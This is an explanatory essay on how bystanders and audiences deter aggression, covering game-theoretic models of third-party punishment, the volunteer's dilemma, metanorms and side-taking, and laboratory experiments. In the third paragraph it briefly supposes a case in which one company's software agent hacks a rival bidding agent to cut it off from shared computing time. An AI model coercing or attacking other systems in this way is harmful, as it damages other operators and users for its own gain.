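# Third-party punishment and audience costs as restraints on aggression between agents

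## Who can make an attack costly, and when that deters it

Third-party punishment and audience costs are two ways that agents other than the victim can penalize aggression. Third-party punishment is a penalty that an outsider imposes on an aggressor, usually at some loss to itself. An audience cost is the penalty that observers impose on a leader who makes a public threat or promise and does not follow through. Experimental economists and researchers who study the evolution of cooperation have done much of the work on third-party punishment, while political scientists who study crises between states have done most of the work on audience costs. Both ideas help explain when an agent that could gain by harming another holds back because of how others would respond.

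Suppose a trader at a street market threatens to overturn his neighbour's stall unless the neighbour gives up the corner pitch. The trader is the aggressor and the neighbour is the target. The threat is a hostile move, which is any action through which one agent gains by harming or threatening another: an attack, a coercive threat, extortion, or an excessive demand that the agent making it can no longer back down from. The other traders are third parties, and they are bystanders until they decide whether to act. They might join together to have the aggressor thrown out, stop minding his stall when he goes for lunch, or do nothing. The aggressor's sister owns half the business, and she may also approve or disapprove of the threat.

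The same roles exist among computer programs. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, includes coercion among the dangers and gives the example of hacking a system to limit its resources. Suppose two companies each run a software agent that bids for computing time on a shared platform, and one agent breaks into the other and slows it down until it stops bidding. The company that deployed the attacking agent has the same role as the sister, and the other bidders and the platform's operator are the third parties. Any third party could cut the attacker off if it noticed the attack and knew whom to blame.

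### Games, threats and repetition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as any situation in which an agent can do best for itself only by anticipating how others will respond. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome. It can reflect anything the player cares about, so a trader who hates hurting people has less to gain from hurting them. A strategy is a plan for what a player will do in every situation it might meet. A set of strategies, one per player, is a Nash equilibrium when no player could raise its own payoff by changing only its own strategy.

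An equilibrium can leave everyone worse off than they could have been. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects and offer each the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves ten years. If both confess, they serve five years each, and if both stay silent, they serve two. Confessing shortens a suspect's sentence whatever the other does, so both confess and serve five years instead of two. Agreeing beforehand to stay silent does not help, because nothing enforces the agreement. Game theorists call such promises cheap talk. If going free is worth 4, two years 3, five years 2 and ten years 0, the same payoffs can apply to two neighbours who would each profit from raiding the other, but who would both be better off if neither did than if both did.

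The public goods game extends this problem to a group. Four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each token a player contributes returns only 0.4 tokens to that player. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with 32. If one player keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, that player ends with 44 and the others with 24 each. Deterring a bully has the same structure, since every trader in the market benefits from the peace whether or not he helped deter the bully.

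A player may also threaten a punishment that it would not want to carry out. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* illustrates this with the chainstore paradox, in which a chain store faces a rival in each of 20 markets, one after another. If every rival believes that the store will always fight, none enters, and "always fight" paired with "never enter" is a Nash equilibrium. But if the rival in the last market does enter, the store does better by colluding with it than by fighting, and no later rival remains to be deterred. The store will therefore collude in the 20th market, so it gains nothing by fighting in the 19th to deter the next rival, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier market back to the first. Reasoning from the end of a game to its beginning in this way is called backward induction.

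A threat is credible if the player would still find it worth carrying out when the moment came. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if it passes this test at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. The test applies to threats by bystanders as well as by targets. If bystanders threaten that they will all refuse to deal with an attacker, the threat deters only if they will still find refusing worthwhile after the attack.

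An agent can make a doubtful threat credible through a commitment, a step that others can believe and that makes going back on its word impossible or damaging to itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tells the story of Cortez, who burned his ships in full view of the Aztecs so that both his soldiers and the enemy knew he could not retreat. Commitments help aggressors as well as defenders, because an extortionist who cannot back down is harder to refuse.

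So far each game has had a known end. A one-shot game is played once, so its players have no future dealings to protect. In a repeated game the same players meet again, and what they do now can affect their later payoffs. How much later payoffs matter to a player depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 by which the player multiplies a payoff for each period of delay. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) models disputes between countries as a game that repeats without end, and fixes δ at 0.9. At that value, a payoff of 1 in every period is worth 10 in total. At 0.5 it is worth only 2.

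The two neighbours can escape the prisoner's dilemma if the game is repeated and each leaves the other alone until the other raids, then raids forever after. If the payoffs are real amounts, peace brings each neighbour 3 per period. A raid brings 4 once and 2 in every later period, so the raider gains 1 now and loses 1 in each period after that. With a discount factor of δ, those losses are worth δ/(1 − δ) today. They exceed the gain of 1 when δ is above one half, so only sufficiently patient neighbours keep the peace. If both knew which round was the last, the arrangement would fail by the same backward induction that defeated the chain store's threat.

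People bring habits from repeated games into the laboratory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that subjects in a prisoner's dilemma intended as one-shot tend to cooperate at first, as if they would meet again, and learn to defect after some rounds. First-round restraint is therefore weak evidence of how people behave once they understand that nobody can hold them to account.

### The deterrence condition

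An aggressor that compares expected gain with expected cost will hold back when

g < r + n·q·p·s

Here g is the expected gain from the hostile move and r is the retaliation the aggressor expects from the target. There are n third parties. Each has a chance q of seeing the move and, if it does, a chance p of punishing the aggressor. Each punisher does harm s to the aggressor.

Suppose the corner pitch is worth 10 to the trader and he expects his neighbour to do 4 worth of damage in return. Each of five other traders nearby has a 0.8 chance of seeing what happens and a 0.5 chance of acting on it, and each one who acts does him another 2 worth of damage. The bystanders add an expected 5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = 4, which brings the total to 8, so the threat is worth making. If all five are sure to see it and the chance that each acts rises to 0.7, they add 7. The total is then 11, and the threat is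 no longer worth making. Either change alone would leave the total below 10.

| Chance of seeing (q) | Chance of punishing (p) | Cost from third parties | Total cost | Does a gain of 10 pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 8.0 | Yes |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 9.0 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 5.6 | 9.6 | Yes |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 7.0 | 11.0 | No |

Because the third-party terms multiply, their product is near zero if any one of them is. Perfect surveillance, for example, adds nothing to the expected cost of an attack if nobody punishes the attacker. More bystanders can make up for a weak willingness to punish, but at the original values each adds only 0.8 to the expected cost, so the market would need eight bystanders.

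A single strong enforcer can deter as well as many weak ones. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, proposed a government that would punish people who break promises so severely that breaking a promise leaves them worse off than keeping it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with armies that executed deserters, which made running away at least as dangerous as standing in line. In the formula, this means n = 1 and a large s. An enforcer that sees 80% of offences and punishes 90% of those it sees would have to do harm of more than 8.3 to deter the trader. States have no such enforcer above them, so the scattered reactions of third parties matter a great deal in their case.

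The formula is crude, and its weakest assumption is probably that third parties act independently. It gives each the same p, regardless of how many others are present or what they do. If each leaves the punishing to the others, which economists call second-order free-riding, p falls as n grows, and a large crowd may deter no better than a small one. If third parties copy one another, a single punisher may lead the others to join in.

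Acting as a block also changes the aggressor's risk, even when the expected cost stays the same. Suppose the five traders in the original example either all punish, with probability 0.4, or all do nothing. The expected cost from them is still 4, but the aggressor now has a 60% chance of escaping third-party punishment altogether, against about 8% when the five decide separately. The formula assumes a risk-neutral aggressor, which considers only the expected cost and so would be equally deterred in both cases. The block would deter a risk-averse aggressor more and a risk-seeking one less.

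Third-party deterrence also assumes that witnesses can identify the attacker. A witness who sees that somebody has wrecked a stall cannot punish the culprit without knowing who it was, and attribution is harder between AI systems than between market traders. Mistakes weaken deterrence because guilty agents sometimes escape punishment and innocent agents sometimes receive it, so attacking adds less to an agent's risk of being punished.

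All of these quantities are the aggressor's own estimates. A trader who puts p at 0.3 when it is really 0.7 will go ahead, even with all five watching, and lose by it. g is measured against what happens if the agent does nothing, and that may be bad for the agent. Hobbes's argument for a ruler began from two people who each fear that the other will strike, and so each have a reason to strike first. An agent in that position has a large g without being greedy. Third parties who would protect it if it waited can lower g as well as raise the cost of attacking.

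### Punishers, partners and audiences

Other people's reactions affect an aggressor in three ways, and direct punishment fits the formula best. The other traders fine the offender, damage his goods or have him evicted, and each punisher usually gives up time or money, or risks revenge.

Losing future partners can deter an aggressor without anyone attacking him. People who have heard about the threat stop lending him change or sharing a van with him. This is the core of community enforcement, in which future partners, and not only the victim, withhold cooperation from an offender. Bystanders may lose little by avoiding a bully, or even benefit, so avoiding him is easier for them than punishing him. How well this deters him depends on the discount factor, δ. If the lost dealings would have brought the trader 1 per period from the next period on, the loss is worth 9 to him at δ = 0.9. Adding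 the neighbour's retaliation of 4 makes 13, which is enough to deter him without bystanders punishing him directly. At δ = 0.5 the loss is worth only 1, and he still gains a lot from the threat. Community enforcement also depends on partners recognising the offender when he comes back. That is far from automatic with software, and Hammond and colleagues suggest unique identifiers for AI agents partly because reputation systems could be built on them.

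The last way an attack can become costly is through an audience the agent answers to, such as voters, a board of directors, the sister who owns half the business, or the company that deployed the software. Such an audience may penalize the agent for threatening or using force at all. This penalty is called a belligerence cost, and it is added to the other costs on the right-hand side of the condition. A belligerence cost of 3 would raise the trader's original total from 8 to 11 and deter him.

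*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models an audience cost in the original sense, a penalty that a leader suffers for backing down and that grows as the public confrontation goes on. It therefore doesn't belong on that side of the condition with the penalties for aggression. Suppose the trader has made his threat, the neighbour has refused, and a fight would leave the trader worse off by 3. He walks away if there is no penalty for doing so, but he fights if losing his family's respect would leave him worse off by 5. The prospect of that penalty might have kept him from making the threat, or it might have encouraged him, because a neighbour who knows that he cannot back down is more likely to give way.

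Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's estimates suggest that audience costs more often encourage the state that bears them to start disputes than deter it. They fitted a model to monthly records of disputes from 1993 to 2007 and inferred each country's audience cost from its behaviour, so the results are model predictions and not observations of actual penalties. In 81% of directed dyads (pairs of countries, with each direction counted separately), raising a country's audience cost made it more likely to start a dispute. It stood firm more often, and its opponents conceded more often. But its opponents also became warier of starting disputes with it, and this deterrent effect was stronger overall than the encouragement. When both countries' audience costs rose by the same amount in the model, peace became more likely in 80% of pairs.

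## Why a bystander would pay to punish

In the deterrence condition, p is the chance that a witness punishes the aggressor. A witness has to give something up to punish, so p depends on what the witness would gain and on whether it expects somebody else to punish the aggressor instead.

Suppose one complaint to the market's owner is enough to get the bullying trader thrown out for a month. A bystander who complains loses c in time and goodwill, but every bystander gains b from the bully's absence, including those who said nothing. Since b is larger than c, a lone witness would complain, but when there are several witnesses, each would rather another did it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled this problem as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985).

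### The volunteer's dilemma

It is an equilibrium for one particular trader to complain while the rest keep quiet. But there is one such equilibrium for every trader, and people who cannot confer have no way of settling on one. If they are all in the same position, the usual prediction is a symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which each bystander keeps quiet with the same probability, k. A bystander will leave the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same to it. Complaining brings b − c for certain. Keeping quiet brings b unless the other n − 1 bystanders all keep quiet too, so

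b − c = b(1 − k^(n−1)), which gives k = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

The chance that all n bystanders keep quiet is kⁿ, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). The table applies this to the trader's threat over the corner pitch, with the same gain of 10 and expected retaliation of 4. He would lose 6.5 if thrown out. The ratio c/b is 0.2, and every bystander sees the threat.

| Bystanders | Chance that each complains | Chance that nobody complains | Trader's total expected cost |
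|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 9.2 |

Two witnesses deter the trader, but ten do not. In equilibrium, the chance that all the *other* bystanders keep quiet is c/b however many there are, because at any other value each bystander would clearly prefer either to complain or to keep quiet. No one complains if the last bystander also keeps quiet, which is more likely in a big group. The expected number of complaints stays near 1.6 for every group size in the table, so even if each complaint did separate damage to the trader, extra witnesses would add almost nothing to his expected loss.

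As the group grows, the chance that nobody punishes rises toward c/b but never exceeds it. So when c is small relative to b, someone usually punishes even in a very large crowd. When c/b is 0.8, there is a 64% chance that nobody punishes even with only two bystanders.

People do better than the equilibrium predicts. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that groups in which nobody volunteered became rarer as size increased. They can account for this by adding some randomness to people's choices, since a large group is then likely to contain somebody who acts. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experimenters typically find the predicted fall in individual volunteering but not the predicted fall in the group's success.

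*Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann, 1993) provides weak evidence that more witnesses can mean less deterrence. In an experiment with 328 students in Mannheim, with c/b at 0.5, 39% of those told they were in a pair chose not to act, against 72% of those told they were in a group of five. If members chose independently, nobody would have acted in 15% of pairs and 19% of groups of five, compared with 25% and 42% in equilibrium. The 15% and 19% are calculated from individual choices, because Diekmann used a questionnaire and never matched the students with one another. The effect of adding witnesses is probably much weaker than the formula implies.

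Some people also want to be the one who acts. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave $10 to everyone in a group except one unlucky member, whom any of the others could help by giving up $1 or $4. Only the first volunteer paid, and subjects had 30 seconds to come forward. Someone who only wanted the unlucky member to get the money would have waited until the last moment, in case another person stepped in. Yet when helping cost $1, 22% asked to volunteer at the first possible instant if helpers were anonymous, and 36% did if the experimenters announced who had paid. At $4, the figures were 15% and 19%. Even at 15%, a group of ten would contain at least one such person 80% of the time, compared with 28% for a pair. But confronting a bully risks revenge, which giving a stranger a few dollars does not, so fewer people may be as eager to do it.

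The dilemma is also easier to resolve when one bystander is the obvious candidate to punish. Diekmann's example is a price cartel in which one member undercuts the agreed price. Every other firm wants it punished, and one can punish it more cheaply than the rest. In the mixed equilibrium, this firm is the *least* likely to act. Experimental subjects did the opposite when they played in pairs. When acting cost one player 10 and the other 50, for a benefit of 100, only 5% of the low-cost players did not act, compared with 81% of their partners. A slight advantage in a larger group did not have this effect. In groups of five where acting cost one player 40 and the others 50, 70% of the low-cost players did not act, compared with 44% of the high-cost players.

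### Second-order free-riding

Unlike in the volunteer's dilemma, a bystander often would not act even if no one else could. Suppose that a bystander loses 3 by complaining, and that each of ten bystanders gains 2 if the bully is removed. One complaint would bring the group 20 in total, but whoever complains ends up worse off, whatever the others do, so second-order free-riding is every bystander's best choice.

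The same difficulty appears in models where people copy whoever is doing well. *Making an Example* (Cimpeanu and Han, 2020) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which a player gains 2 by exploiting a cooperator, 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection, and loses 1 when exploited. A punisher cooperates, but gives up 1 to take 3 away from anyone who defects against it. A defector who meets a punisher therefore ends with −1 and would have done better to cooperate. But the punisher ends that meeting with −2, while a cooperator who never punishes would end it with −1 and does just as well as the punisher in every other meeting. As long as some defectors remain, cooperators who don't punish do better than punishers, so others copy them. Once too few punishers are left, defecting again earns more than cooperating.

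The disadvantage of being a punisher depends on how often punishers have to act. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, point out that punishers lose little where they are common, because few people then offend, and that a modest advantage to groups with punishers can be enough for punishers to persist. It is harder to explain how punishment could start, because the first punisher in a population of defectors faces offenders everywhere and has no one to share the burden of punishing them.

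### Punishing those who fail to punish

One proposed answer is that bystanders punish offenders because they would otherwise be punished themselves. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called a rule that punishes people for failing to punish a metanorm. In computer simulations he published in 1986, a norm tended to collapse when players punished only offenders, because they stopped enforcing it, but it held when they also punished those who let an offence pass.

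The traders could fine any witness who fails to complain after an attack. If nine others each take 0.5 from him, he loses 4.5, which is more than the 3 he would have lost by complaining. But collecting a fine is also a nuisance, so each of the nine needs a reason to do it. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson dealt with this in 1992 with a single rule that requires everyone to punish anyone who breaks it, including anyone who fails to punish when required. If everyone else follows the rule, each person does best by following it too.

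This needs a lot of surveillance. Everyone can see a wrecked stall, but a bystander who did nothing can claim he was looking the other way. The rule also has to be common already. If only two of the nine traders collect fines, a silent witness loses 1 in fines but saves 3 by not punishing. Boyd and Richerson concluded that such punishment can stabilize almost any behaviour, whether or not it benefits the group. The same fines could enforce a rule that every trader pays the bully's family a share of his takings, and that anyone who objects, or fails to denounce an objector, loses his pitch.

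### Punishing only in company

Boyd, Gintis and Bowles model punishers who act only when they have enough support. The model puts people into random groups of 18 that stay together for 25 rounds on average. At the start, members can give up some of their payoff to signal that they are willing to punish. Everyone then chooses whether to contribute to a common benefit, and punishers act against those who do not contribute only if at least τ others have signalled. Otherwise, they lose only the payoff they gave up to signal.

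Punishers also lose less as more people join in. In the model, when m punishers penalize one offender, each loses K/m², where K is what a lone punisher would lose. Four punishers therefore lose a sixteenth of K each and a quarter of K in total. The reasoning is that a heavily outnumbered target can do little to hurt anyone.

Free-riding is limited here because some punishers are indispensable. In a group with exactly τ + 1 of them, one dropout ends punishment and cooperation for everyone, including the dropout. Each member of a larger coalition would gain by leaving, and signalling in a smaller one achieves nothing. Natural selection favours punishers when groups at the threshold are common enough for the gains there to outweigh the losses elsewhere, and the population can then settle into a stable mixture of punishers and others. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles also modelled people who cooperate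 when they see enough signals but never punish. These free-riders spread, but they replaced non-punishers who did not cooperate at first, and the share of punishers stayed about the same.

Punishers could also spread from very small numbers, though under narrower conditions. Group members had to be slightly related, at a level estimated for human foragers, and each contribution had to produce a total benefit four times what the contributor gave up. Then punishers who needed one to three companions could invade a population that had no punishers. When τ was 3, so that only four of the 18 members had to punish, groups achieved about two thirds of the gains possible at higher thresholds. When contributions produced only twice what the contributor gave up, rare punishers could not get established.

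*A Narrow Road to Cooperation* (Boyd and Mathew, 2007) discusses another way for punishment to get started. In the model it reviews, by Christoph Hauert and colleagues, people can opt out of the joint project and work alone. Loners displace defectors when everyone is defecting, and cooperators can then displace the loners. The model may suit a joint hunt, but it fits aggression badly because the target of an attack usually cannot opt out.

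Bystanders in a coalition need a way to signal to one another that they are willing to act, and the signal must be burdensome enough to deter those who would signal and then not take part. If punishing in a group were no less of a burden on each punisher than punishing alone, punishers would have to be much more common before they benefited from it. An aggressor can try to exploit the need to coordinate by striking before the bystanders can confer, or the need for numbers by threatening them one at a time. Numbers also help aggressors. Four traders who want a neighbour's pitch can threaten him at less risk than one can.

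### What a punisher may get back

Punishing may benefit the punisher. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, argue that it shows onlookers what sort of partner the punisher would be. Some people do best by dealing honestly when others trust them, for instance because they expect favours in return. The same circumstances tend to reduce their net loss from punishing, because a grateful victim may repay them and their many partners may protect them from revenge. So a person who punishes selfishness is more likely than average to be trustworthy, and onlookers have reason to prefer punishers as partners.

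Punishing can persuade an onlooker to trust the punisher only if trustworthy people are sufficiently more likely than exploitative ones to lose little by punishing. Suppose that, when trusting a random stranger, the expected loss from exploitative people is twice the expected gain from trustworthy ones. Trustworthy people must then be more than twice as likely as exploitative ones to lose little by punishing.

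Jordan and colleagues tested the idea online in a two-stage game. In the first stage, one player decided whether to share money with another, and an unaffected player, the signaller, could pay to punish a refusal to share. In the second stage, a new player, the chooser, decided how much money to entrust to the signaller. The experimenters tripled whatever the chooser sent, and the signaller decided how much to return. Choosers could base the amount they sent on what the signaller had done in the first stage, and signallers knew this when they decided whether to punish.

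Among 397 pairs in which punishing was the only available signal, 41% of signallers punished. Choosers sent punishers 16 percentage points more of their money than they sent non-punishers, and punishers were more trustworthy, returning 8 points more. In a second condition, with 393 pairs, signallers could also share money, and only 30% punished. Choosers sent punishers just 4 points more than non-punishers, and punishers were no more trustworthy after controlling for sharing. Choosers sent sharers 37 points more than non-sharers, almost as large a difference as when sharing was the only signal. Researchers have since repeated the experiment with language models.

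This is good evidence that punishment can earn trust, and that how much it earns depends on what else the bystander could do. If comforting a victim works like sharing money in this experiment, a bystander who wants a good reputation will comfort the victim and leave the bully alone, which does nothing for deterrence. The reputational motive also requires an audience that the punisher expects to deal with later. Reputation cannot be the whole explanation, since some people in laboratory games pay to punish strangers even when they are anonymous. The model is about punishing selfishness, but the same motive could also encourage unjust punishment. Where onlookers take hostility to newcomers as a sign of loyalty, a trader could earn their trust by joining in against one.

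A punisher may also want to deter potential attackers. Cimpeanu and Han added punishers who give up 1 unit of payoff to advertise each punishment, and defectors who heed the warning and cooperate with those punishers. When the two meet after a warning, both earn 1. A defector who ignores the warning ends with −1 but leaves the advertiser with −3. Advertising is therefore worthwhile only if enough defectors heed the warnings, and Cimpeanu and Han suggest that neither type would do well without the other. Even when advertising works, it protects only the punishers who advertise, because the deterred defectors go on exploiting other cooperators. The model's punishers also retaliate only for wrongs done to themselves. A bystander who punished on someone else's behalf might earn the same fearsome reputation, but that goes beyond the model's result.

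Fear of being the next victim gives a bystander a more direct reason to act. Suppose that complaining costs 1 and that an unpunished bully will steal 10 from one of n bystanders, chosen at random. Stopping him is then worth 10/n to each bystander. With two bystanders that is 5, so c/b is 0.2 and both fail to act only 4% of the time. With ten bystanders it is 1, the same as the cost of complaining, so nobody gains by acting. A larger crowd therefore weakens deterrence both because each bystander can leave the work to others and because each is less likely to be the next target.

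If the bully would go on to rob everyone in turn, stopping him is worth about 10 to each bystander, no matter how many there are. An aggressor therefore has good reason to persuade bystanders that his quarrel is with one neighbour and will end there. Fear can also help him, because a frightened bystander may join him if that is an easier way to stay safe than opposing him.

### Choosing the same side

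So far the bystanders have all agreed about whom to punish. *A Solution to the Mysteries of Morality* (DeScioli and Kurzban, 2013) starts from the fact that they may disagree. Bystanders who back opposite sides in a dispute end up fighting each other, so each wants to back the side that the others choose. Suppose two bystanders each lose 1 if they back the same party and 5 if they split. It is then an equilibrium for both to back the target, and also for both to back the aggressor.

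Bystanders could all take the same side by always backing the party of higher status. This avoids conflict among them, but DeScioli (2016) notes in *The side-taking hypothesis for moral judgment* that powerful people then learn they can exploit everyone below them. When the aggressor has higher status, the contribution from third parties in the deterrence condition becomes negative, because bystanders help the aggressor or discourage the target from fighting back.

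When bystanders back their own friends, the two sides are often evenly matched, and small quarrels grow. DeScioli cites ethnographic accounts of societies without strong police in which a trivial squabble drew in hundreds of people. Siding with friends may protect a well-connected target, but it leaves a target with no friends unprotected.

DeScioli and Kurzban propose that moral judgement evolved as a way to avoid both problems. Observers compare what each party did and side against whoever did the more serious wrong. If they share the same rules, they all choose the same side, but they do not always side with the same people. Everyone else in the market would then side against a high-ranking trader who threatened a junior one.

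This works only if bystanders agree about the rule and about what happened. DeScioli gives the example of a dispute over resources, in which one side may be wrong under a rule against stealing and the other under a rule against refusing to share. Either rule would coordinate the observers equally well. An aggressor can therefore try to win bystanders over before attacking, for instance by convincing people at the market that the neighbour had taken the corner pitch unfairly.

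DeScioli argues that moral condemnation serves more to coordinate observers than to prevent harm, and points out that people have condemned harmless or useful things, including interest-bearing loans and scientific inquiry. These cases count against theories in which punishment exists to promote cooperation, but they are weaker evidence for side-taking in particular, since metanorms can also keep pointless rules in force. The side-taking theory is also better at explaining which side a bystander joins than why a bystander joins one at all. DeScioli's answer is that people in close communities have ties to both parties and will damage at least one relationship whatever they do. This doesn't explain why a stranger passing through, who has no such ties, would get involved.

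Even among people who know each other well, judging by conduct is only one stable way for bystanders to choose sides. DeScioli expects them to go by rank or alliances instead in some areas of life, because a bystander who alone ignores the local custom ends up on the losing side. A trader who thinks the senior man in a dispute is in the wrong may still back him if he expects everyone else to.

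## What people do when they can punish on a stranger's behalf

Experimental economists measure willingness to punish by giving people money and letting them spend some of it to reduce a stranger's earnings. Fehr and Fischbacher did this with students in Zurich in *Third-party punishment and social norms* (2004). The students never learned one another's identities, so a punisher could not expect favours later.

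### Bystanders compared with victims

The first experiment added a third player to the dictator game, in which a dictator decides how much to give to a recipient who has nothing. The dictator had 100 points and could give away up to 50. The third player had 50 points and could spend them to punish the dictator, who lost 3 points for each point spent. Third players stated in advance how much they would spend on punishment for each possible gift, a procedure known as the strategy method.

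Almost two thirds of the 22 third players punished dictators who gave less than half. They spent an average of 14 points on punishing a dictator who gave nothing, which reduced the dictator's total by 42, and close to zero on one who gave half. Dictators who gave nothing still ended up with about 58 points, slightly more than the 50 left to those who shared equally.

In the second experiment, two players had 10 points each and could keep them or pass them to the other player. The experimenters tripled any points passed. Keeping the points always earned a player 10 more than passing them on, so this was a prisoner's dilemma. Of the 24 third players, 46% punished someone who had defected against a cooperator, and 21% punished when both players had defected. Players who defected against a cooperator lost an average of 10.05 points to punishment, which almost exactly cancelled their gain from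 defecting, while those who defected against another defector lost only 1.75.

Neither game contains an attack. A dictator who gives nothing in one game is unfair but takes nothing from the recipient, and a defector in the other withholds a benefit. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about how people respond to threats or violence.

Fehr and Fischbacher also compared bystanders with victims. In one condition, each participant could punish the player who had treated them badly, and in the other, a player from another group. No two people could punish each other's offender, so they could not trade favours. The table shows the average results, with the offender's gain set at 10 points in both games.

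| Offence | Offender's gain | Loss if the victim can punish | Loss if one third party can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator gives 10 points less than an equal share | 10 | 13.6 | 6.2 |
| Player defects against a cooperator | 10 | 25.2 | 9.3 |

Retaliation by the victim made both offences unprofitable, but punishment by a single third party did not. In the prisoner's dilemma, third parties punished almost as often as victims (59% against 67%) but spent much less. People who had defected themselves were less inclined to punish another defector, although 40% of them still did so as third parties when the victim had cooperated.

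Fehr and Fischbacher concluded that enforcing the norm would take more than one third party, and that several are often present in real life. But adding bystanders helps only if they don't leave the punishing to one another.

### Several third parties at once

Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2025), in *Collective Sanction Enforcement*, studied third-party punishment with 516 people at Newcastle University in Britain and Ashoka University in India. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma could each gain 16 points by defecting, whatever the other did. Some pairs had one third party and others had three. Each third party could spend up to 10 points to punish a player, who lost 3 for every point spent. In another version, the three third parties could then spend points to punish one another for how they had treated the players, which made a metanorm possible.

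In an experiment in Newcastle, 83% of lone third parties punished someone who had defected against a cooperator. When there were three third parties, each punished less often and less heavily, but together they took more from the defector than a lone third party did. When the three could also punish one another, each punished the defector about as much as a lone third party did.

Some third parties punished cooperators too. Deterrence therefore depends on how much more a player loses by defecting than by cooperating. The table gives average losses when the other player cooperates, calculated from the payoffs that Kamei and colleagues report.

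| Third parties | Defector's loss | Cooperator's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcastle, one | 11.7 | 1.6 | 10.2 |
| Newcastle, three | 22.0 | 4.0 | 18.0 |
| Newcastle, three who can punish one another | 30.0 | 7.6 | 22.4 |
| Ashoka, one | 3.8 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Ashoka, three | 20.3 | 5.1 | 15.2 |
| Ashoka, three who can punish one another | 16.5 | 8.1 | 8.4 |

Since defecting brings 16, it paid in Newcastle when there was one third party. With three third parties, the difference between defecting and cooperating was not statistically significant. When the three could punish one another, defecting clearly lost money, but only for a player whose partner cooperated. A player who expected the other to defect still did better by defecting too.

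At Ashoka, only 37% of lone third parties punished a defector who had exploited a cooperator. Having three third parties almost eliminated the gain from defecting, but defecting became clearly profitable again when they could punish one another. Third parties at both Ashoka and Newcastle punished people who had let a defector off, but only those at Newcastle also punished people who had punished a cooperator. A metanorm that leaves people free to punish cooperators, as the one at Ashoka did, can't do much for deterrence.

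Kamei and colleagues link the difference between the sites to historically looser kinship ties in Britain, but an experiment at one university in each country is weak evidence for that explanation. It gives stronger evidence that the benefit of adding third parties, or of letting them punish one another, varies from place to place.

The players' behaviour changed much less than their incentives. In Newcastle, 67% of players cooperated when there was one third party, 81% when there were three, and 63% when the three could punish one another. None of these differences was statistically significant. Everyone played only once, so the players had to guess how third parties would behave.

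### When the prospect of punishment changes behaviour

Expecting punishment can deter selfish behavior even when the expectation is wrong. Lergetporer, Angerer and colleagues (2014), in *Third party punishment increases cooperation in children*, studied 1,120 children aged seven to eleven in Merano, Italy. In each pair, both children had two tokens and could keep them or pass them to the other child, in which case the tokens doubled. In some pairs, each player had an observer of the same age, who could give up a token to destroy all the player's earnings if the player kept the tokens. The children cooperated 25% of the time without observers and 58% with them.

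The observers punished in only about 8% of cases, while the players had expected punishment in 51%. A child who expected 64% of partners to cooperate, the average expectation, would do better by cooperating if the chance of punishment was above about 44%. Cooperating therefore looked better at the expected rate of punishment, but at the true rates of punishment and cooperation, defecting earned about 4.0 tokens and cooperating 2.3.

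Fear of punishment was only part of the explanation. Children also expected their partners to cooperate more often when observers were present (64% against 51%), and some cooperated because they thought the other child would. Bystanders could similarly ease the fear of attack that gave Hobbes's two people a reason to strike first.

The children did not find out the results until three months later, so they could not learn that observers rarely carried out the threat to punish. Players who met the same observers repeatedly might have learned this. Each observer had only one token and had to give it up to punish, which may be why so few did. *Costly third-party punishment in young children* (2015) reports that children punished unfair divisions less when they had to give something up to do so. Lergetporer and colleagues also point out that they had no condition in which observers could only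 watch, so part of the increase in cooperation may have come from being seen.

Younger children responded similarly in a repeated game. Bašić, Bindra and colleagues (2021), in *The Roots of Cooperation*, found that third-party punishment doubled cooperation among 929 children aged three to six. Letting them reciprocate, either directly or towards someone who had treated a third child well or badly, did not raise cooperation overall.

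The threat of punishment seems to have changed behaviour less among the adults in Zurich. Fehr and Fischbacher's dictators gave an average of 24.5 points out of 100 when a third party could punish them, while dictators in experiments without punishment typically give around 20% of what they have. This comparison is between different experiments, so it can't rule out a larger effect. But a high rate of punishment doesn't by itself show that behaviour changed much.

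### Whether the laboratory exaggerates punishment

People in an experiment know someone is studying them, and they may punish to make a good impression. In *Audience effects on moralistic punishment*, Kurzban, DeScioli and O'Brien (2007) showed third parties a real decision from an earlier session. One player had trusted another to split $40 evenly, but the other had kept $39. Each third party had $7 and could spend any part of it to reduce the offender's earnings by three times the amount spent.

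In one condition, third parties sealed the money in envelopes and dropped it into a bin, so that not even the experimenter could know who had paid what. Nine of 24 (38%) punished. In the other condition, they had to count out the money in front of an experimenter, and nine of 19 (47%) punished. The effect on how much they spent was larger, and significantly more people spent over half of their money when the experimenter would know. Across this experiment and a second one using a prisoner's dilemma, an audience increased punishment even when the experimenter was the only observer.

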